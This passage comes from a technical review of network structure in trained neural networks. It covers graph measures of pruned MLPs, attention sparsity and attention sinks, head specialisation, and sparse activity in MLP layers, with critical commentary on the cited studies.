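In a scale-free graph, the share of nodes with degree $k$ is roughly proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$ for some constant $\gamma$. Most nodes have few connections, but hubs are far more common than in a random graph. If $\gamma$ is 2, nodes with 40 connections are a sixteenth as common as nodes with 10. In a random graph with an average degree of 10, a node with 40 connections would practically never occur. A scale-free layer would pass most of its information through a few neurons. Confirming that a layer is scale-free is difficult because a neuron can't have more connections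 than the neighbouring layers have neurons. The range of degrees is therefore short, which makes it hard to distinguish this formula from other heavy-tailed distributions, which also produce more hubs than chance would.

A small-world graph combines short paths with high clustering, which means a node's neighbours are often connected to each other. Neither property carries over well to an MLP. A neuron's neighbours are all in the layer before or the layer after, and no two of them are connected, so the standard clustering coefficient is zero whatever the network has learned. Every forward path from input to output also has the same length, one step per layer.

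Researchers therefore have to adapt these models. Zhang and colleagues describe a small-world layer in which each neuron first connects to its nearest inputs, and some of these connections then move to random positions. Most of the neuron's connections come from one region of the input, and a few come from farther away.

Global efficiency is the average of $1/d$ over all pairs of nodes, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them. Pairs with no path count as zero. In an MLP, many of these shortest paths run partly backwards, for instance from one input up to a hidden neuron and down to another input, and no information travels that way. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information travels easily, though people often read it that way.

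The network from the first section that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $|x_3 + x_4|$ shows how misleading this can be. Before pruning, 24 of its 45 pairs of neurons are one step apart and 21 are two steps apart, so its global efficiency is 0.77. After pruning splits it into two halves, its efficiency is 0.36, but its answers are exact instead of approximate.

A motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often than in comparable random graphs. Whether a pattern qualifies depends on which random graphs are used for comparison. For example, a neuron with $k$ incoming connections forms $k(k-1)/2$ patterns in which two neurons feed a third, so the total number of these patterns depends only on the degrees. The smallest pattern in an MLP whose count depends on more than the degrees has four neurons, with two in one layer both connected to the same two in the next. Zambra, Maritan and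 Testolin (2020) found in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* that learning shaped the topology of MLPs that started fully connected.

Some networks don't have these restrictions. Elumalai, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025), in *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks*, built classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from random, small-world and scale-free graphs. Each graph had 32 nodes, where each node is a small processing unit and connections can skip ahead. The type of graph made almost no difference to the results. The networks found 88.2%, 88.0% and 87.8% of the positive cases respectively, and the shares of negative cases they correctly identified were just as close.

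They then removed as many connections as they could before training without hurting performance. Under the pruning rule that removed the most, average modularity in the random graphs rose from 0.27 to 0.40 and global efficiency fell from 0.56 to 0.45. Modularity also rose and efficiency also fell in the small-world and scale-free graphs. Elumalai and colleagues present this as a trade-off between modularity and efficiency, but they compared the pruned graphs only with the unpruned ones. Removing the same number of connections at random would show how much of the change comes from sparsity alone.

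### What wiring these methods produce

Some features of the final wiring follow directly from the training method. In the 99% sparse MLPs that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, SET kept all neurons active, while RigL kept 59% and CHTs 54%. One would expect SET to keep more neurons, because its random regrowth can reconnect a neuron that has lost most of its links.

The rule for removing connections also affects the degrees. Ranking by absolute weight lets weakly connected neurons disappear. An alternative, relative importance, divides each weight by the total weight at either end of the connection:

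$$R_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{kj}|} + \frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}$$

If a neuron has only one incoming connection, the first term of that connection's relative importance is 1, however small its weight. Relative importance therefore protects neurons with few connections. Two researchers could train similar networks on the same task and find different numbers of hubs because they used different rules to remove connections.

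Pruning can produce hubs too. In *Structural network measures reveal the emergence of heavy-tailed degree distributions*, Kang, Moore and colleagues found heavy-tailed degrees and a few pathways of dominant weight in MLPs pruned into lottery tickets. As pruning continued, the graph measures changed before accuracy collapsed, so they could be a useful warning that a network is close to its pruning limit, whatever the hubs indicate about its computation. However, pruning rules can concentrate connections independently of the task, as SynFlow did in untrained networks.

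Robustness tests suggest that counting connections can miss which ones matter. Sulyok and colleagues removed connections from their trained networks without retraining. Removing the strongest first reduced accuracy to its minimum within the first few per cent of connections removed. When they removed the weakest first, accuracy often fell only slightly even with 80% of the connections gone, especially in the networks with random regrowth. Most connections in these graphs therefore contributed little, yet each counts as much towards a neuron's degree as the strongest one. Some were not learned, because each round of regrowth adds connections with random weights.

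The two kinds of network also differed in robustness, which Sulyok and colleagues explain by the sizes of their weights, without referring to hubs or short paths. Random regrowth produced more medium and fairly large weights, so more of the important connections survived when the weakest were removed first. Random removal hit these important weights more often, and the networks with random regrowth coped slightly worse with it on three of the four datasets.

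### Different wiring with the same accuracy

Liu and colleagues asked how much the wiring of equally accurate networks can differ. Since the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, they first needed a way to match neurons across networks. They compared two neurons by the inputs they use:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of inputs connected to the two neurons being compared. If one neuron uses inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the other uses 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four inputs and their distance is 0.5. An algorithm pairs the neurons in a layer of one network with those in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, then moves on to the next layer. The average distance over all layers is 0 for identical wiring and 1 for networks that share no connections.

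One experiment used ten MLPs with 0.6% of the possible connections, each differing from the previous one in only 1% of its connections. The largest distance between any two was about 0.2. Training all ten with SET on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, increased the distances to about 0.6, but every network reached between 87.3% and 88.0% accuracy. Ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 from unrelated random wiring remained very different, and their accuracies ranged only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

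The growing distance is not surprising, since SET keeps adding connections at random. At a distance of 0.6, two neurons with equally many inputs still share about 57% of them, which is more than the distance may suggest. The measure also treats all inputs as equally different, although neighbouring pixels in an image often carry nearly the same information, so two networks could use adjacent pixels for the same purpose and appear to have nothing in common.

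The wiring still mattered. Liu and colleagues saved the connections of even sparser networks at several points during SET training, then retrained each saved network from new random weights with its connections fixed. Wiring from later in training led to higher accuracy, so SET had found better positions for the connections, although many different arrangements can evidently be good.

This makes it risky to interpret the wiring of a single network. A hub in one network may have no counterpart in the next, so a claim about how a task organises a network needs evidence from several training runs. Looking for features that recur across networks is more promising. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* supports the idea that independently trained networks can develop related structure, which becomes visible once their neurons are matched. *Pruning deep neural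 networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* reports a recurring feature in networks trained on simulated insect flight. Although their detailed wiring could vary, all 858 networks pruned to 93% sparsity had lost every connection from the same input, the initial angular velocity of the insect's head-thorax segment. The authors suspect that this input was redundant.

### Graphs of neurons that are active together

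The graphs so far show which neurons are connected. A co-activation graph instead links neurons whose activities are correlated. Two neurons in the same MLP layer are never directly connected, but if both respond to the same inputs, they will have a strong link in the co-activation graph. A strong weight, however, may produce little correlation if other inputs dominate the receiving neuron. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* borrows this approach from brain research, where scientists often infer links between regions from correlated activity.

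Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, applied it to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They ran a model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the model's perplexity on that text from these correlations. For Pythia-160M, a small research model, the probe explained 89% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 43% for a similar probe that used activations. The comparison favours the correlations, because the correlation matrix for 768 neurons has about 590,000 entries and so describes how the model processed the text in much more detail than the activations do.

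Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs. They averaged the correlation graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over many texts and identified the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of them were hubs in every single text. The researchers then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Neurons set to zero | Drop in accuracy |
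|---|---|
| Random | Less than 1% |
| Highest activation | At least 20% |
| Highest degree | 45.4% in the smallest model, 69.8% in the largest |

These appear to be relative drops, so a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would fall to about 24%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options.

So the hubs matter, and not only because their activations are large. But the experiment doesn't show that the models rely on the pattern of correlations. Zero ablation removes everything a neuron contributes, including any role unrelated to its links, and a drop to chance performance looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a particular function. Mean ablation would be a less disruptive test.

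The "neurons" here are the entries of the residual stream, 768 in Pythia-160M, not the neurons inside the MLP. Rotating the stream's axes would leave the computation unchanged but change the correlations, and could make the hubs disappear. The hubs may be the few dimensions that carry unusually large values in language models, though the comparison with high-activation neurons suggests that this doesn't fully explain them.

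### Comparisons with the brain

Several of these studies draw parallels with the brain. Kang and colleagues consider the resemblance between pruned MLPs and brain networks compelling evidence that both are optimal for processing information. Deng and Jin take the comparison further in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, which studies two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B. They used transcoders, which are substitutes for MLP layers, trained to reproduce a layer's output with a large set of features, few of them active at once. For each layer, they linked features that were active together across a million tokens of educational web text.

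They report that both models have four properties of the cortex, with similar values: small-world topology, modular communities, scale-free hubs, and a mismatch between structure and function. They also found that hubs and communities had interpretable meanings, related to syntax or word forms, for example. They suggest that learning to predict text pushes a model towards a brain-like organisation.

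Small-world topology and hubs are common in many kinds of networks. When Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced small-world networks in 1998, their examples were a worm's nervous system, the power grid of the western United States and film actors who had appeared together. Finding these properties in a language model therefore doesn't show that it resembles a cortex more than a power grid.

Co-activation graphs are especially likely to have these properties. If 50 features are active on the same token, and we link every pair, that token alone creates 1,225 links in which all the features are neighbours of each other. High clustering follows even if the 50 features were chosen at random. Correlations have a similar effect. If $A$ correlates with $B$, and $B$ with $C$, then

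$$\rho_{AC} \geq \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}$$

If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Many studies of brain activity also build their graphs from correlations, so part of the resemblance between brains and trained networks may come from using the same method on both.

Hubs could have an equally simple origin. A few words make up a large share of any text, while most words are rare. Features that respond to common words will be active alongside many others, and so become hubs even if they play no special role in the model's computation.

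A fair test needs a null model, a comparison that keeps these simple causes but removes the organisation in question. Deng and Jin mention none in the summary of their findings. One could shuffle which features are active on which tokens, while preserving how often each feature is active and how many are active per token. If the shuffled graph is just as clustered and has the same hubs, those properties are not evidence of how features work together. One could also repeat the whole analysis, including the training of transcoders, on a language model with random weights. This would show how much of the structure comes from the architecture, the text and the transcoders before the model has learned anything. Comparing models trained on real and scrambled text would then test whether learning to predict language is responsible for the rest.

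## What sparse attention shows about attention heads

The connections in a weight graph stay the same after training, whatever the network reads. Attention creates new links between tokens for every text, and in trained language models most of these links are very weak. It is tempting to conclude that attention is sparse and that each head has a narrow job, but this mixes up three separate claims:

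- **A head attends to few tokens.** This concerns the attention weights on a particular text.
- **A model needs few heads.** This concerns what happens when researchers remove heads.
- **A head's weight matrices contain many zeros.** This concerns the parameters.

Each claim can be true without the others. The first section described models with sparse attention and dense weights, and one with dense attention and sparse weights. A task could also depend on a single head that attends to every token. Zeros in a head's query and key matrices are weak evidence because many different pairs of matrices produce the same attention.

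### Measuring sparsity without exact zeros

If a head gives token $j$ the score $\ell_j$, softmax turns it into the attention weight

$$A_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_t e^{\ell_t}}$$

The exponential is always positive, so every token receives some attention. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as few tokens, and their choice can determine the answer. Suppose a head puts 0.1 of its attention on one token and 0.001 on each of 900 others:

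| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens with more than a tenth of the largest weight | 1 |
| Tokens needed to cover 90% of the attention | 801 |
| Effective number of tokens, based on entropy | 631 |

The last measure is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy, $-\sum_j A_j \ln A_j$, as the head's attention weights. The head looks extremely sparse by the first measure and diffuse by the other two.

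*Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) shows that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a head can have few high-scoring tokens and still spread most of its attention over many tokens. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the number of tokens above a suitable threshold grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Yet covering 90% of the attention takes about 61% of the tokens in a long text.

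They also found that in each of five real language models, the number of tokens with more than a tenth of the largest weight grew more slowly than the text in at least 96% of the heads they could assess. But the number of tokens needed to cover a given share of the attention was still hard to predict. When they fitted a curve to attention on texts of about 4,000 tokens and extrapolated to 128,000, the prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5.

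*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (Fasina, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) uses a less intuitive definition of sparsity. It reorders the tokens and heads so that similar ones are close together, then measures how compactly a set of simple block patterns can describe the attention matrix. A matrix with equal attention everywhere needs only one such pattern, so the most diffuse head possible would count as very sparse.

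Some alternatives to softmax, such as sparsemax and entmax, can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero. But as *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out, their weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. A head therefore has to attend to at least one token, even when none in the text is useful to it.

### Attention sinks

Consider a head that processes the last word of "The keys to the cabinet". It puts 0.9 of its attention on "The" and 0.1 on "keys", with almost nothing on the other words. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights:

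| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| keys | 0.1 | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |

The output is (0.09, 1), so "keys" contributes about eleven times as much as "The" while receiving a ninth as much attention. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would wrongly conclude that the head mainly uses "The".

In many heads of trained transformers, a token attracts a very large share of attention from many other tokens. Such a token is called an attention sink, and in language models it is often the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites several studies which found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, including in the Llama and OLMo language models. Attending to such a token lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream.

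The attention on "The" still affects the output, though. Removing "The" and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 would change the output to (0, 10), ten times as large as before. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink as an implicit gate. If the first token's value vector is approximately zero and it receives weight $A_0$, the output is

$$o \approx (1 - A_0)\sum_{j \geq 1} \tilde{A}_j v_j$$

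where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $\tilde{A}_j$ is its attention weight after rescaling the weights without the sink. The sink determines how strong the output is, and the other tokens determine its content.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with an experiment in which every head had an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero. The extra key could not contribute any content, but it became the sink, and the first token no longer attracted unusual amounts of attention. The models performed about as well as before. Changing softmax so that the weights can add up to less than one also reduces this excess attention. According to the survey, one such change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

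Sinks complicate every measure of attention sparsity because attention concentrated on a sink does not show that the head has found one relevant word. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a thousand tokens. One token covers 90% of the attention, so the head looks as sparse as possible, but its output is essentially an average over a thousand tokens. A head that puts 0.999 of its attention on the sink also looks sparse, but it is mostly idle on that text.

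Attention sinks don't always have small value vectors, so this also needs to be checked. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. In the early and middle layers of the largest model, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, which fits the idea that the heads are idle. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length. Heads with these sinks added nearly the same vector to every part of the image, which suggests that they were broadcasting shared information.

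Idle and broadcasting sinks look alike in a plot of attention weights, but they responded differently to interventions. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero made little difference, while giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted the model. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution was disruptive. When Fesser and colleagues added gates that let heads reduce their own output, idle sinks disappeared but broadcasting sinks became more common.

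Even sinks that serve the same function can have different origins. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components: a constant added to the queries, the first MLP layer's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Architectures that lacked any one of them still developed sinks, so the same attention pattern in two models is not evidence that they contain the same circuit.

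### How many heads a model needs

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) showed in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that trained transformers could lose many of their attention heads with little damage. They attached a gate to each head in a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the original sentence, and penalised open gates. In an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 BLEU points. The heads that survived longest were specialised, often in roles with a clear linguistic interpretation.

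Paul Michel and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that trained models contain redundant heads. But a redundant head, like a redundant weight, was not necessarily idle, and the studies reveal little about how many tokens the remaining heads attend to.

Later research confirmed that heads specialise, but showed that how many a model can do without depends on the task. The best-known specialised head is the retrieval head, which finds relevant information far back in a text. Early studies identified these heads by checking whether they attended to the words the model was copying into its answer. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes newer methods that measure attention between a question and the relevant passage, which also work on realistic questions where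 the model doesn't copy the answer word for word.

*HydraHead* (2026) tested how much one model, Qwen3-1.7B, depends on such heads. Ablating four or five of these heads, about 1% of the model's 448, made it fail to find a fact hidden in a long text. Ablating randomly chosen heads did far less damage. The important heads were scattered across many layers, so measuring how many heads each layer can lose would not have identified them.

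Most other heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. Some researchers call them streaming heads, because they can process an endless stream of text while storing only the latest tokens and a few initial ones that serve as sinks. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) saves memory by keeping the whole text available only to the retrieval heads. A streaming head is sparse because it does not attend to distant text, but it may still spread its attention over many of the nearest tokens.

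Specialised heads appear in many models. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) studied several model families and found that only a small share of heads in each mattered for eight functions involved in reasoning. The maps of important heads were similar for models of the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen3, which the study attributes to their shared design and training data.

Whether heads specialise also depends on the amount of training data. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small versions of BERT, an early language model, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that follow grammatical relations emerged only with enough data. In a simplified mathematical model, the change happened abruptly at particular dataset sizes. A model without specialised heads may therefore have seen too little data, even if its architecture allows them.

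*Less Is More* offers some evidence against specialisation. The 2025 study compared the roughly 4,000 tokens that were most important for each of the 32 heads in one layer of Qwen3-8B while the model worked on a competition maths problem. The sets overlapped substantially, and the study concludes that a shared set of important tokens governs attention during reasoning.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model had generated about 20,000 tokens at that point, so each set contained around a fifth of the text, and even random sets of this size would share a fifth of their members. Sinks and recent tokens would add to the overlap. Two heads can also use the same token differently, because each has its own output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. The result is a good reason to let heads share a list of tokens to save memory, but weaker evidence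 that they do the same work.

A head's role can also change with the text. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* cites evidence that the heads involved in retrieval vary with context, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* notes that heads can help or interfere with each other. A list of retrieval heads is therefore best understood as a summary of how heads behaved on the texts used to identify them.

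### Closing attention links after training

Instead of searching for order in existing attention patterns, Draye and colleagues used the on-off gates described in the first section to close as many links as possible. The gate between token $i$ and token $j$ is open with a probability that depends on the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$:

$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i^\top k_j}}$$

The head's output becomes $\sum_j G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$, so a closed gate blocks a link completely. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the prediction loss stays below a target $\tau$. In practice, the weights are adjusted to reduce

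$$\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)$$

where $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. The factor $\lambda$ changes during training. It rises when the loss is above the target, which makes accuracy more important, and falls when the loss is below it, which makes closing gates more important. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

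| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. The targets were slightly above the original losses, so the models became a little worse at prediction, with perplexity rising by about 2% and 4%. OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on a range of standard tests.

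In GPT-2, a head now had far fewer than one open link per token on average, so for most tokens it read nothing. An ordinary head can't do this because its attention weights must add up to one. The gates remove that constraint, and with it the need for a sink. Attention to the first token fell to approximately zero from the sixth layer onwards, whereas in the original GPT-2 it stayed high through the later layers. Some of the attention that disappeared therefore probably did nothing in the original model.

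Draye and colleagues trained two tiny transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on open attention links and one without. Both gave correct answers in the examples shown, but the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits to be added, and the next layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

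### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

Draye and colleagues used activation patching to test whether sparse attention also simplifies circuits in language models. This method compares two similar prompts with different correct answers. One prompt might say that an event lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should continue with a number above 63, while the other starts the event in 1301. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced one head's activations with those from the second. They ranked heads by how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct answer, then counted how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference.

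In GPT-2, the circuit for copying a string of letters shrank from 61 of the 144 heads to 9 when attention was made sparse. The remaining heads showed a clear pattern known from earlier work on copying, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across all the tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse models had between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer links.

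The reduction in the circuits' links is less impressive than it sounds. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links than the original, and the sparse OLMo-7B about 230 times fewer, so on average their circuits use a larger share of the remaining links. Zhang's pruned vision transformers showed the same effect with weights. The reduction in heads is better evidence of simplification because the method doesn't remove heads directly. But several heads in the sparse GPT-2 were almost completely inactive, which would shorten the list of important heads for any task.

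Draye and colleagues also traced how features in GPT-2 influence each other, using transcoders to represent what the MLP layers compute. Accounting for 90% of the influence between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from features related to "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Examining why each head attended where it did is practical with five heads but difficult with dozens.

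The circuit comparisons lack a control, because they use the original models rather than dense models that received the same additional training. Draye and colleagues did train such a control in a separate experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version, with about 0.4% of its links open, found hidden facts about as reliably as the dense one (91.9% against 91.8%). But they compared only the two models' performance, not their circuits, and describe the result as preliminary.

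### A partly reorganised model

Draye and colleagues tested whether a sparse version of GPT-2 shows more clearly how the original works, with only unimportant links removed. They ranked the attention heads in both versions by importance. On two tasks, about 40–50% of the top heads were the same, which suggests that the training did more than remove unimportant links.

How much similarity this shows depends on how many heads Draye and colleagues compared. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14% of their members, and sets of 60 would share about 42%. The paper doesn't give a chance level for heads, but it does for individual links. The open links in a sparse head matched 5–10% of the strongest links in the corresponding dense head, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads, so the similarity is small but above chance.

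They conclude that the training reorganises the computation as well as removing parts of it. They consider this a success because their aim was a model that is easier to understand. For someone who wants to understand the original GPT-2, however, the reorganisation is a limitation. A circuit found in the sparse version suggests where to look in the original, but at least half of the important heads may be different, so the explanation has to be tested again in the original.

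A model with GPT-2's architecture can predict text almost as well with only 0.22% of its links. This doesn't mean the original GPT-2 relied on so few, because the remaining weights had more than a million training steps to adapt.

### Models trained with sparse attention from the start

Many developers build sparse attention into a model to save computation on long texts. If heads in these models developed different roles than in dense models, this would show that specialisation depends on the architecture as well as the task. The evidence concerns groups of heads and whole models more than individual heads, but it suggests that the division of work changes.

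Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies*, studied a design called Native Sparse Attention. Each layer combines three branches. One reads a window of recent tokens, one reads compressed summaries of blocks of text, and one selects a few blocks to read in full. They trained small models of 340 million parameters with different branches missing:

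| Model | Common-sense questions | Finding a simple key, 2,000 tokens | Finding a long code, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three branches | 43.8% | 100% | 79.2% |
| No selection branch | 43.5% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| No window branch | 43.8% | 100% | 99.4% |

Without the selection branch, the models could no longer retrieve information reliably, though they answered common-sense questions about as well as before. Removing the window branch did not cause this retrieval problem, because part of the selection branch learned to read recent tokens instead.

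Retrieval of long codes improved without the window branch. Hu and colleagues suspect that the window is easier to learn and becomes a shortcut, so the selection branch is trained less. When they put the two kinds of attention in alternating layers, accuracy at finding a number in a text of 8,000 tokens also rose, from 52.2% to 97.8%. The division of work on the same task can thus depend on which kinds of attention share a layer.

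Restricting attention during training does not necessarily make it more selective. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with about a billion parameters, trained either with full attention or with each token reading only a few blocks of text. The block-trained model did not learn to concentrate its attention enough. When it could read the whole text, its perplexity worsened slightly, from 16.5 to 16.7, and it found a hidden fact in a text of 8,000 tokens only 32% of the time. The model trained with full attention always found it.

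Shen and colleagues explain this by how softmax affects training. With full attention, raising the weight of one token lowers the weights of all the others, so the model learns to ignore irrelevant text. With block attention, the softmax doesn't include the excluded tokens, so the model receives no training signal about them at that step. The heads have less need to learn to ignore those tokens because the selection rule already excludes them.

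Their own method alternates between full and block attention during training and rewards the model when both give similar outputs. This concentrated attention more than training with either kind alone. When each token could attend to at most 256 others, the resulting model averaged 60.3% on common-sense tests, about the same as the dense model's 60.0% with full attention.

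## What sparse activity shows about MLP layers

MLP layers are sparse in a different way from attention, in that most of their neurons contribute little on any one token. This could mean that each neuron, or each group of neurons that fire together, specialises in certain inputs, but neurons can also be inactive most of the time for other reasons.

### Where the zeros come from

In an untrained network with ReLU, about half the neurons are active on any input, because random starting weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often.

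Li, You and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that training makes MLP activity much sparser. In T5-Base, a Google language model that uses ReLU, the share of active neurons fell from about 50% before training to an average of 2.7% after it, and no layer ended above 12%. In a vision transformer, the share was 6.3%. That model normally uses GELU, a smoother function, so they switched it to ReLU to get exact zeros they could count. Larger models were sparser, but in wider layers the number of active neurons rose even though the percentage fell.

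Every neuron in T5's first layer was active on at least some tokens, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of tokens.

This sparsity is not evidence that a network has learned meaningful categories. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active, even though the labels had nothing to do with the images. Sparsity also appeared with random images.

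They suspect that the training process itself is responsible, and showed for a simplified model that the first training steps push activations down. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a layer's output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the $v_i$ are independent random output vectors with mean zero. The expected squared error for a target $y$ is

$$\lVert y \rVert^2 + \sum_i a_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i \rVert^2$$

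Until training has made the output vectors useful, every active neuron just adds noise, so lowering its activation reduces the error whatever the target is.

Most current language models use GELU or SiLU, which multiplies a neuron's weighted sum $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here the share of active neurons depends on a threshold that researchers have to choose. Take five neurons:

| Weighted sum | ReLU output | SiLU output |
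|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 |

With ReLU, two neurons are active. With SiLU, five are active at a threshold of 0.01, three at 0.1 and one at 0.5.

The gated layers in current models complicate this further because they multiply the SiLU output by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. A second sum of 20 turns a small output of −0.14 into −2.8, and a second sum of 0.01 turns a large output of 2.86 into 0.03. As with magnitude pruning, rescaling can change these values without changing what the network computes, so no fixed threshold has the same meaning in every model.

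A more useful measurement is how many activations one can discard before something downstream changes. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) studied four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated layers. They tried to use a selection of earlier activations to predict when neurons in the middle layer would be active. The predictions hardly changed when they kept only the strongest 5% of neuron activations in every earlier layer and replaced the rest with a typical inactive value. By this measure, models without exact zeros are about as sparse as the ReLU models of 2022. However, the two percentages measure different things, and the largest model in the study has only 1.5 billion parameters.

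### Neurons that fire together

If different tokens activate different neurons, an ordinary MLP layer might already work like a mixture of experts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tested this on T5 models. They built a co-activation graph in which the link between neurons $n$ and $m$ has the strength

$$\sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. They then divided each layer into groups of 32 neurons so that strong links mostly fell inside groups. A small router predicted which groups would be most active on each input, and only those groups ran.

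The results for T5-Large, using 20% of the neurons in each layer, included a comparison with random groups. The "ideal" choice computes every activation first and then picks the groups with the largest totals:

| Groups | Choice of groups | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | None needed | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
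| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Co-activation | Router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

The model kept most of its accuracy with a fifth of its neurons, but with an ideal choice of which groups to use, random groups did nearly as well as groups of neurons that tend to activate together. On 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of the neurons were active, so a fifth of the neurons can include many of the strongest ones however the groups are formed. High accuracy after this conversion is therefore evidence of sparse activity, not of natural groups.

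The router's performance is the better evidence for groups. It did 1.3 to 4 percentage points better with co-activation groups, so their activity is easier to predict. Grouping neurons with similar input weights worked about equally well, which makes sense because such neurons respond to similar inputs. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) later showed that standard language models can also be fine-tuned as mixtures of experts without adding parameters.

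### Whether the groups have distinct functions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues examined what such groups do in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023). They defined 576 small classification problems of three types: telling apart two senses of a word, recognising true facts, and language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each problem, they ranked the neurons by how well each neuron's activation alone separated the two answers, and called the top 1% specialised.

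They then divided each layer of T5's encoder into 16 groups with the MoEfication method and counted the groups that contained more specialised neurons than chance would explain:

| Network and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

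A quarter of the random groups in the trained network passed the test for word senses. The test treats the 529 word-sense problems as independent, but one neuron can be good at many of them, and a random group that contains a few such neurons will pass. So the grouping adds little for word senses and much more for facts and tasks.

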